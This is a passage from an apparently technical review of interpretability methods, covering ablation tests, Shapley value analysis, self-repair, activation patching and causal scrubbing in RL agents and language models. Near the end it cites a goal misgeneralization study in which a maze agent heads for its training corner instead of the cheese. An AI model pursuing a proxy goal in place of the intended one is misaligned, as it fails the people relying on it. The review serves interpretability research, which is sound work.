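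Norton counted a unit as active if its average activation was above 0.01. Pong agents had between 1 and 11 active units in FC1, Breakout agents between 17 and 26, and Space Invaders agents 42. Pong agents with ordinary trained filters had between 58 and 64 active units.

Norton used two tests to find out whether the agent's play depends only on the active units. The *remove* test sets the active units to zero, and the *keep-only* test sets all the others to zero. Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21.

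| Filters | Active units | Intact score | Keep-only | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 15.2 | 14.8 | −21.0 |
| Random | 2 | −3.8 | −4.3 | −21.0 |
| Random | 2 | −5.2 | −5.5 | −21.0 |
| Random | 1 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −21.0 |
| Random | 1 | −11.2 | −11.6 | −21.0 |
| Random | 1 | −11.5 | −10.9 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | 19.7 | 19.6 | −21.0 |

The agents with the fewest active units in this table, one or two, lost more points than they won. But some agents with few active units played very well. Three trained with the same settings had 5, 7 and 11 active units and scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7.

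Removing every active unit from a layer that nothing bypasses leaves almost no signal that depends on the screen. The later layers then receive nearly the same input at every step, so the agent repeats one action and loses. The crash to −21 is therefore close to guaranteed, and is weak evidence for Norton's claim that the active units form a bottleneck. The agent with trained filters crashes just as badly, although all 64 of its units are active and it has no narrow bottleneck.

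Norton also applied the remove test to 47 copies of three agents, saved at different points in training. The score was −21 every time, even for the earliest copies, and Norton concluded that the bottleneck exists before the agent learns to play. However, two of the three earliest copies already scored −21 without ablation and the third scored −18.55, so the removal could barely lower their scores.

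The keep-only test is more informative because it could have failed. A unit that outputs 5 on one step in a thousand averages 0.005, so it counts as inactive, but it might still determine an important move. If the agents depended on units like this, their scores would have fallen. The largest fall in the table is 1.1 points, so the active units are close to sufficient for the score. For the agent with trained filters, the test had nothing to zero, so its change of 0.1 roughly indicates the noise between evaluations. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, since most of the units it zeroes are already silent or nearly so. It also doesn't show whether the agent needs every active unit, or what it needs them for.

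### When the agent can ignore the screen

Norton's results in Freeway show that a crash can mean little. In this game, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, and cars only knock it back. An agent that always presses "up" therefore scores about 22 without using the screen, which is about 65% of the roughly 33.5 that the best agents reach.

In one run with four active units, removing them lowered the score only from 22.0 to 21.9. Another agent had no active units and still scored 21.1, because its biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums) were enough to make it press "up". Norton uses "vestigial" for active units that don't affect the score, and concludes that a count of active units needs an ablation to support it. In two other runs with random filters, removing the active units cut the scores from 20.8 and 21.2 to 0.0, and Norton counts these as functional bottlenecks.

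But those two agents scored no better than an agent that always presses "up", so their scores are no evidence that they used information about the traffic either. Without the active units, the biases determine which action the agent repeats. If that action is "up", the score stays near 22, and otherwise it can fall to zero. One of the two runs makes this explanation very likely. Removing its active units from FC1 gave a score of 0.0, but removing the active units from the next layer gave 22.4, slightly more than the intact agent scored. Both removals destroy the information about traffic, so the difference must come from which action the agent repeats after each. Replacing each unit's output with its average would show whether the agent needed anything from the units beyond a constant.

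### Does unit 54 encode value?

Norton examined each of the three active units (42, 47 and 54) in one Pong agent. The *Fisher ratio* compares how far apart a unit's average activations are for different actions with how much the activations vary within each action. It was 0.724 for unit 42 and 0.801 for unit 47, but only 0.014 for unit 54. Unit 54's activation was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the agent was about to go up, go down or stay still, yet removing the unit cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4.

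Norton's explanation is that unit 54 encodes value. Its activation has a correlation of 0.516 with the agent's estimate of future reward, and the network computes both that estimate and its actions from the same layers.

This doesn't explain a drop during play, because the trained agent chooses its moves without using the estimate. Since the score did fall, unit 54 must affect the actions. The correlation doesn't distinguish unit 54 either, because unit 42's is almost the same, at 0.513. Norton adds that a small network could predict the estimate almost perfectly from all three units. This is expected, since the agent itself computes the estimate from FC1, where only these three units are active.

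A unit can be essential to a decision even if its activation carries no information about that decision. Suppose one unit outputs the ball's height plus some irrelevant quantity, and a second unit outputs only the irrelevant quantity. A later layer subtracts the second output from the first and moves the paddle to the resulting height. The second unit's activation is unrelated to the chosen action, but without that unit, every move would be off by the irrelevant quantity.

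Unit 54 may also supply a constant that later layers depend on, like unit d in the toy agent. Norton's follow-up paper, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), makes this plausible. Norton explains that most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the random filters give FC1 nearly the same large input on every screen. At the start of training, a typical unit is either on for all screens or off for all of them, and the units that are always off never learn. A unit that survives may well have a large average activation, and zeroing the unit would remove that average. If replacing unit 54 with its average restored the score, the agent would need only the constant from the unit.

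Similar results exist for language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then picked the 1% of coordinates that the probe relied on most. Setting these "value neurons" to zero in a single layer cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Accuracy was 74.6% when random coordinates were set to zero instead.

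The model clearly depends on something in those coordinates, but it may not be an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues warn that the chosen coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Setting such a coordinate to zero disturbs the model a lot whatever the coordinate encodes, and randomly chosen coordinates are a poor control because most of them have much smaller activations. The damage wasn't completely general, though. Removing the value neurons from one layer barely affected the recall of facts, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

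### Activity is a poor guide to use

Researchers have often tried to predict which units matter without removing them. In the robot-arm study, the experimenters searched for the image that most activates each filter. Zeroing one of Jaco's first-layer filters cut success from 81% to 72%, or about 11 of the 125 targets, even though the image found for that filter was almost black, as if the filter were dead.

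Meyes and colleagues studied an agent that swings up a pole on a cart and balances it. Before any units were removed, single units correlated only weakly with the agent's actions, but their combined activations alternated between two distinct patterns while the agent balanced the pole, one for each direction of the cart. Removing 20 neighbouring units at a time usually left the return about the same, but removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail.

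Meyes and colleagues also compared the units' correlations before and after ablation. In this task, the removals that most raised the remaining units' correlations tended to give low returns, while in the pendulum task higher correlations went with higher returns. They infer that the first task needs units with general roles and the second needs specialised ones. However, the changed correlations may be a result of the agent's failure rather than its cause, because an agent that has dropped the pole sees different situations and takes different actions.

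Norton's follow-up shows that the number of live units can be just as misleading. The original paper used this number to measure a game's complexity. Norton then subtracted the average Pong screen from every screen before it reached the random filters. The game and the filters stayed the same, but the number of live units rose from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63. All the agents now reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none had done so in 50 million steps on unaltered screens. Norton therefore withdrew the claim about complexity. The follow-up also checked whether the live units are the ones the agent uses to play, and the check failed in three experiments.

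Agents with more live units didn't always play better either. In Breakout, dividing FC1's learning rate by 49 left 36 to 46 units alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but the agents scored lower. Norton notes that the lower learning rate may itself have slowed their learning.

A score can still be useful if removal confirms its predictions. *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) tested an agent that had to look at whichever object gave a reward, in tasks that sometimes repeated. The experimenters scored each neuron in the agent's memory and called the high-scoring ones "episodic" and the rest "abstract". They then removed neurons in order of their scores. Removing abstract neurons made the agent take longer to settle its gaze on an object. Removing episodic neurons had little effect on that time until almost none were left, but it quickly reduced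 the agent's success on the first trial of a task it had met before. General damage would have harmed both abilities, so these results are much better evidence of separate functions than a single drop in reward.

### Switching off a learned steering signal

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested a language model that they had steered to favour preferred answers over rejected ones in a dataset of AI feedback. They caution that how often a feature is active doesn't show how useful it is, and they used ablation to measure usefulness directly. They kept the model's weights fixed and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken these features at one layer. If $x$ is the layer's activation vector, the steered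 version is

$$x' = x + \sum_i v_i\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is the amount of steering that the adapter chooses for it on the current input.

The experimenters ablated the steering amounts $v_i$, not the model's own features. To "ablate style features", they set $v_i$ to zero for every feature related to formatting, punctuation and the like, so the adapter left those features unchanged. They did the same for "alignment features", which relate to ideas such as honesty and safety. Zero is a natural replacement because it means "no steering", though combining it with the remaining steering may still give later layers unusual inputs.

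The effect was measured in models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters using the training loss, which is low when a model gives preferred answers higher probability than rejected ones.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full steering | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment steering set to zero | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style steering set to zero | 5.12 | 3.21 |
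| Both set to zero | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style steering | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Steering style features lowered the loss much more than steering alignment features did. Activity would have been a fair guide here, because the adapter also raised the proportion of active features that were stylistic and lowered the proportion related to alignment. Ferrao and colleagues put the average effect per style feature at nearly 37 times that of an alignment feature in the smaller model and nearly 6 times in the larger one. These averages divide by every feature in the category, although the adapter steers only 95 or 58 features at a time on average, so comparing the losses directly is safer. The feature labels are also approximate, because they came from an automated classifier that agreed only moderately with people.

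The result concerns how the adapter lowers this loss, not how well the model answers. The larger model solved 75.7% of the problems on a school mathematics test without the adapter, and none with full steering.

The last row of the table comes from the other kind of ablation study, in which the altered system is retrained. For the larger model, switching off style steering in the finished adapter raised the loss to 3.21, but a new adapter trained without it reached 2.62. The finished adapter therefore depends on style steering, even though another adapter can do nearly as well without it.

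Setting both kinds of steering to zero raised the larger model's loss by 1.64. Setting each to zero separately raised it by 0.21 and 0.75, a total of 0.96, so much of the combined effect appears only when both are zero.

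## Why can removing one part at a time mislead?

Removing two parts together can do more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. In the extreme case, removing either one alone does no damage. Suppose the toy agent always takes its most probable action instead of sampling. Units a and b both indicate which side the goal is on, so setting either one to zero does no harm, but setting both to zero leaves the agent guessing because it has no other information about where the goal is. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither.

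Parts are *redundant* when they carry the same information, so that the agent can lose either one without harm. An experimenter can sometimes detect redundancy by measuring more finely instead of removing more parts. In the toy agent, recording action probabilities would show that removing *a* alone makes the correct direction less likely. But suppose a later unit passed on *a*'s value whenever it was nonzero, and *b*'s value otherwise. Removing either one would then leave every probability unchanged, and the experimenter would have to remove both to see that the agent uses them. A layer with 256 channels has 32,640 pairs to test, and the redundancy may involve three or more channels.

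### Fitting contributions to many lesions

Researchers who studied evolved agents met this problem early. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, proposed an early version of the contribution analysis that informational lesioning later extended. If $m_i$ is 1 when neuron $i$ is intact and 0 when it is not, the predicted performance is

$$p(m) = f\Big(\sum_i c_i m_i\Big),$$

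where $c_i$ is the neuron's contribution and $f$ is a curve that never decreases. The algorithm fits the curve with the contributions held fixed, then adjusts the contributions with the curve held fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. For the toy agent, a and b would each get a contribution of ½, with f(0) = 0.5 and f(½) = f(1) = 1. The flat part of the curve represents the redundancy.

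Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried the method on a ten-neuron network they had wired by hand. Single lesions missed three neurons with overlapping roles. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect on performance. Their algorithm used 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions and identified all the neurons that mattered. Its predictions for a separate test set had a correlation of 0.998 with true performance.

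They then analysed three evolved agents that foraged and navigated. In all three, the method gave a high value to a "command neuron" that switched the network between modes of behaviour, which agreed with their earlier analysis. The neurons that drive movement had values near zero in one agent, which could sense its position, but high values in the other two, which used feedback from these neurons as a form of memory.

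This work grew into *functional contribution analysis*. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) applied the method to single connections as well as neurons. The method predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion results did.

The formula can't represent every interaction, though. Because $f$ never decreases, removing a given neuron must always push the prediction in the same direction, whatever else has been removed. No choice of contributions and curve can therefore fit the toy agent, whose unit d and constant −5 cancel each other. Removing either one makes the agent always go the same way, so it is correct half the time, but removing both restores perfect performance.

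### The Shapley value

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, instead measured each part's contribution using an idea from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's earnings fairly when each member's worth depends on who else is on the team. Their method, *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*, treats the parts of a network as the team members and the network's performance as the earnings.

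Let $v(S)$ be the performance when only the parts in the set $S$ are intact. The experimenter starts with all the parts removed and restores them one at a time in some order. A part's Shapley value is the improvement when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \big[v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is an order, and $S_i(R)$ contains the parts that come before $i$ in that order.

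The toy agent's performance is 1 if a or b is intact and 0.5 if neither is. Restoring a first raises performance by 0.5, and restoring b then adds nothing. If b is restored first, b adds 0.5 and a adds nothing. Each unit's Shapley value is therefore (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, so the analysis detects both units, while single removals detect neither. The values add up to 0.5, the difference in performance between having both units and neither.

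Shapley's formula is the only one with all four of these properties. The parts' values add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that never affects performance gets zero. The fourth property is that if performance is the sum of two scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. A network with 20 parts has more than a million combinations of parts, and each extra part doubles the number. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* explains that early versions of the analysis needed the network's performance under every combination, or at least an approximation of it.

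One solution is to test some combinations and predict the rest. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) did this with existing data on a small worm that moves towards attractive chemicals. Other researchers had used lasers to destroy different combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and a statistical model predicted the results for the others. When Kaufman and colleagues tested the model on measurements they had held back, it explained 65% to 80% of the variance. On average, the worm did better without one of the pairs. That pair helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals, so a part that lowers performance on one task may be useful for another.

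The other solution is to sample the orders at random and average the improvements. This estimate is unbiased, and its typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders. Each order still requires a new test for every part. With 256 channels, 1,000 orders and 16 episodes per test, an experimenter would have to run about 4 million episodes.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) nevertheless applied the method to a very large network, the language model Mixtral 8x7B. It has 32 layers of eight "experts" each and uses two experts per layer for each piece of text. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. They measured the experts' contributions to simple arithmetic and a few other tasks, then tested the arithmetic values by removing experts and giving the model mathematical word problems,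 on which the intact model was about 65% accurate. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-value expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. This is good evidence that the values predict how much removing experts harms performance on a related task, though the model is not an agent acting in an environment.

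### A paradoxical lesion in a Space Invaders agent

Fakhar and Hilgetag used both single lesions and Shapley analysis on their Space Invaders player. They produced the agent by simulated evolution rather than gradient-based reinforcement learning. Their algorithm mutated and recombined networks, changing both the weights and the wiring, and kept the ones that scored best. They ran it 32 times and picked the network with the highest score.

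The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. It receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game and chooses among six actions. It plays rather badly, scoring 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag replaced its inputs with noise, so it does use the screen.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed neurons one at a time, two of the inputs, −1 and −9, seemed to matter most (inputs have negative numbers), and removing neuron 0 did little. But cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. This is odd, because removing neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with the neuron's ten others.

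The Shapley analysis, by contrast, ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and its self-connection first among the connections. It also gave a large negative value to the connection from input −4 to neuron 0, even though cutting that connection alone made no particular difference.

A small circuit explains this. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 strongly excites it, but its inhibitory connection to itself keeps its activity low enough for other actions to win. One of these is the action of neuron 4, which depends on input −1. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and wins whenever input −1 weakens, so the agent does nothing. Also removing the connection from input −4 stops the overactivity, and the agent plays normally again.

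| Self-connection of neuron 0 | Connection from −4 to 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | normal |
| cut | intact | poor, because "no action" wins too often |
| intact | cut | normal |
| cut | cut | normal |

Neuroscientists call this a *paradoxical lesion effect*: a second lesion reverses the harm done by the first. They first described it in cats.

A simplified calculation with only these two connections shows why their Shapley values have opposite signs. Let normal play be worth 1 and poor play 0. Restoring the self-connection first changes nothing, but restoring it second raises performance from 0 to 1, so its average effect is 0.5. Restoring the connection from −4 first lowers performance from 1 to 0, but restoring it second changes nothing, so its average effect is −0.5. These averages are the Shapley values.

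The circuit explains the values of the connections well, but it doesn't fully explain why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons. Removing neuron 0 always cuts both connections at once, which is harmless, so its high value must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that a seemingly independent check can support the wrong ranking. They measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values.

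Evolution produced this circuit by adding an inhibitory connection that cancelled a harmful one, though it could have removed the harmful one. The result proves that single-lesion experiments can give misleading results in a network of 19 neurons, but it doesn't show how often agents trained by gradient descent contain such circuits.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

Two parts can have the same Shapley values in agents that use them very differently. The table compares four pairs. In the first row, the experimenter removes a and b from the toy agent by setting them to zero. In the second, the experimenter replaces each with a value from a random episode, independently of the other. The third row describes an invented agent that needs both parts to do better than chance. The last row gives the results for unit d and the constant −5, with a and b intact.

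| Pair | Neither part | Either part alone | Both parts | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, set to zero | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| a and b, resampled | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| d and the constant −5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The Shapley value is 0.25 in the first three rows, whether one part is enough, the parts' effects add up, or neither is useful alone. In the last row it is zero, although removing either part alone ruins half the agent's choices. So while a part that never makes a difference always has a value of zero, a part that does make a difference can have that value too.

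Measuring the *interaction* between two parts separates these cases. The interaction is the pair's joint contribution minus the contribution of each part when the other is missing. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the parts contribute more together than separately. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured the interactions between all pairs of connections and found the strongest positive one between the two connections in the "no action" circuit. Because each pair requires several Shapley analyses, they reduced the number of orders from 1,000 to 100, which made the estimates less certain. The number of paradoxical effects they found also depended on the cutoff they chose for strong interactions.

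Another problem is that a Shapley value is computed largely from damaged networks. A part is equally likely to be restored at any point in the order, so about half of the comparisons use a network missing at least half of its other parts. The measured contributions may therefore partly reflect spoofing, which weaker lesions would reduce. Averaging also hides rare combinations of removals that do great harm, so the earlier criterion for calling parts unused covers every combination.

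Even a perfect measurement of a part's contribution doesn't explain what the part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to find the two important connections, but they had to examine the neurons' activity to discover that one suppressed the effect of the other. Dixit and colleagues likewise say that their method shows what each part contributes but not how.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed that lesions may explain little, even in a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game,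 so an experimenter could label those that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that aren't specific to any game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag cite this study as evidence against removing one part at a time, but removing combinations would not solve the problem. If a game needs $k$ transistors and none has a substitute, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$, whether it adds or stores a bit. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat a single operation, so that a lesion's effect is easier to interpret. For an agent, this would mean testing it in situations that call for only one skill, such as steering around an obstacle. The experimenter would need some idea of the agent's skills beforehand, and these situations might be unlike anything in its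 training.

### When later parts seem to compensate

In the toy agent, b does the same thing whether or not a is present. In larger networks, removing one part can also change what later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. They replaced the output of one layer of attention heads with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and other later layers that normally lowered that answer's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score.

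Researchers call this *self-repair*, although the network's weights stay fixed. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary for it. An earlier theory had attributed self-repair to training with dropout.

Self-repair can happen without a part that detects the damage and switches on. Suppose one unit adds 10 to an action's score, and a later unit always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. The total is 5. If the experimenter removes the first unit, the later one has nothing to subtract and the total is 0. The score has fallen by 5 rather than 10, so the later unit seems to have repaired half the damage, even though it followed the same rule throughout.

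Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation for self-repair. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal for the answer, then varied that signal by a dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two. If later parts switched on only when the signal was lost, their contributions should stay level and then rise past some point. Instead, the contributions followed a roughly straight line:

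$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what the later part contributes at $\lambda = 0$. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the part worked against the signal, like the unit that always subtracts half. Lines fitted at three doses also gave good predictions at two doses in between.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, though other smooth curves might fit the data as well as a straight line does. It is weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way, because the main experiments used one task and parts whose weights linked them to words about truth and falsehood.

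The dose scale also shows how zero ablation can mislead. Suppose a unit outputs 10 when the goal is on the left and 14 when it is on the right. The halfway value is 12, and a dose of 1 is a difference of 2 from that value. Setting the unit to zero in a left-goal episode gives a dose of 6, which strengthens the signal for "left" sixfold instead of removing it. In a right-goal episode, the dose is −6. Any compensation by later units would respond to these exaggerated signals.

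To look for backups directly, an experimenter can remove the parts already known to matter and then test all the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each candidate by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect with the known parts removed} - \text{effect in the intact network}.$$

When part a is removed from the toy agent, part b's effect on performance grows from 0 to 0.5, while part c's stays at 0. No measurement of single parts in the intact network can reliably distinguish b from c. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part until the main parts are removed.

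Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task described earlier. Removing the three attention heads mainly responsible lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads for this task. The growth score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was not just picking out heads that respond to any damage. They also removed the three main heads while holding the backups they had found at their normal outputs. The right name's lead then fell sharply, which confirms that changes in these backups had been maintaining it.

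This search needs only two tests per candidate, plus two shared ones, so it takes much less computation than a Shapley analysis. But the experimenter has to know the main parts already. In the toy agent, removing a alone has no effect on performance, so the experimenter would need other evidence, such as a probe result, to start with a. A search may also miss backups made up of many small contributions. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a circuit and running the same search on the rest of the network revealed no strong, compact backup, but it notes that this doesn't rule out a more widely spread one.

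### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Redundancy can also make ablation and *activation patching* give opposite results for the same part. Activation patching copies a part's value from a run on one input into a run on another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching can reverse a decision that ablation leaves unchanged, even if no later part compensates.

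Suppose an agent adds the values of two units and goes right if the sum is positive. Each unit outputs 1 when the goal is on the right and −0.5 when it is on the left, so the sum is 2 or −1 and the agent always chooses correctly. Now suppose the goal is on the left and we change one of the units.

| Change to one unit | Its new value | Sum | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −1 | left |
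| Set to zero | 0 | −0.5 | left |
| Set to its mean | 0.25 | −0.25 | left |
| Copied from a right-goal episode | 1 | 0.5 | right |

Patching either unit sends the agent the wrong way, but ablating either one doesn't change its choice. Someone who used only patching could conclude that each unit controls the decision, and someone who used only ablation could conclude that neither matters.

The interventions disagree because they measure different quantities. If a unit has weight $\beta$ and value $\alpha(x)$ on input $x$, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ changes the sum by

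$$\beta\,\big(\alpha(A) - \alpha(B)\big),$$

whereas zero ablation changes it by $-\beta\,\alpha(B)$. Patching therefore depends on how much the unit's value differs between the two inputs, and zero ablation depends on how far its current value is from zero. Either change can be larger. Mean ablation is closer to patching, because if the two inputs are equally common, it changes the sum by exactly half as much. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, it gives a dose of 0, and patching gives a dose of −1.

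These formulas assume that the parts' contributions add up and that changing one part doesn't affect the others. Real networks often violate the second assumption, since later layers take the output of earlier ones as input. Khemais compared the additive model's predictions with the actual behaviour of small networks trained on an artificial task, using 39 ablations. The more the parts interacted, the worse the predictions tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

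## Can swapping activations show what information a feature passes on?

Copying a feature's value from one run into another can show that the value matters, but not which information in it the later layers use. Suppose a channel in a maze-solving agent responds both to the goal's position and to the walls around it. If an experimenter replaces the channel's activations with those from a random maze and the agent changes direction, the cause could be the new goal position, the new walls or both. To find out, the experimenter can copy the activations from a maze with different walls but the goal in the same place.

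### Matched and mismatched swaps

Let $z(x)$ be the quantity that the experimenter thinks feature $F$ passes on, such as the goal's position. Let $\pi_{F(x')}(x)$ be the agent's action distribution when it receives input $x$ but the feature has the value it took on another input, $x'$. If the feature affects the actions only through $z$, a *matched* swap should change nothing:

$$\pi_{F(x')}(x) = \pi(x) \quad \text{whenever } z(x') = z(x).$$

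If the agent does use what the feature passes on about $z$, some *mismatched* swaps should change the actions:

$$\pi_{F(x')}(x) \neq \pi(x) \quad \text{for at least some } x, x' \text{ with } z(x') \neq z(x).$$

Real networks rarely meet the first condition exactly, so experimenters compare the average size of the change under the two kinds of swap.

The experimenter needs both the matched and the mismatched test. If a feature passes the matched test, it does not influence the actions through anything that varies while $z$ stays the same, but an unused feature would pass too. Passing the mismatched test shows that the feature is used, but almost any used feature would pass it, whatever information it carries.

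In the toy agent, units a and b both encode the goal's side. Unit c encodes the wall's colour, which the agent ignores. The table shows the average total variation distance after a swap, assuming the wall's colour is unrelated to the goal's side.

| Hypothesis | Matched swap | Mismatched swap |
|---|---|---|
| b passes on the goal's side | 0 | 0.482 |
| b passes on the wall's colour | 0.241 | 0.241 |
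| c passes on the wall's colour | 0 | 0 |

Only the first hypothesis passes both tests. The second fails the matched test because two episodes with the same wall colour often have the goal on different sides. The third fails the mismatched test because nothing depends on c.

A stricter test compares the mismatched swap with a real change in the input. If only b comes from an episode with the goal on the other side, the agent chooses at random, because a still encodes the true side. If a also comes from that episode, the agent goes to the other side with probability 0.982, exactly as if the goal had moved. So if a swap has less effect than moving the goal, the information may also be reaching the later layers by another route.

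The matched test is easier to pass when $z$ includes more detail. If $z$ is the whole input, every matched swap replaces a value with itself, so the feature is certain to pass. The experimenter should therefore look for the least detailed $z$ that still passes. The tests also can't distinguish between two quantities that always vary together. If the wall were red in every episode with the goal on the right, "the goal's side" and "the wall's colour" would allow the same swaps.

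### Testing a whole explanation at once

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, extends matched swaps from single features to explanations of a whole network. In one of its examples, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether either condition holds, and part C doesn't matter. A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) can therefore be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input.

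The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the hypothesis calls important, it picks a random input that matches the original in the information that part supposedly carries, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. It makes all these swaps in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before, even though its activations come from many different inputs.

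Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. One hypothesis specified which three components pass information to the output, what that information is, and where two of the three get it. Swapping activations according to this hypothesis preserved 88% of the performance, on a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled labels. Adding a claim about where the third component gets its information lowered the figure to 72%. Testing the fuller hypothesis meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, so it had many more ways to fail.

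A high score doesn't prove an explanation correct. A network may use a shortcut and also have a part that suppresses the shortcut when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the shortcut works, the suppressing part only hurts performance, so an explanation that omits it can score higher than it should. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results. He thinks the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy network.

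### A mouse that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known use of matched swaps on a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2023). It is a mouse that sees an image of the whole maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

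The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze, they saw a patch of positive activations move with it in 11 of the channels. They proposed that these channels depend only on the cheese's position in the image.

To test this, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into a run on the first, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. In the matched condition, the second maze was random except that its cheese was in the same place as in the first. In 200 mazes, they measured how often the swap changed the mouse's most probable action at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. In a separate test on 30 mazes, they measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares.

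The table also includes results for single channels from an earlier post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023).

| Channels swapped | Measure | Same cheese position | Different cheese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | top action changes at the fork | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese channels | average change in probabilities | 0.88% | 1.26% |
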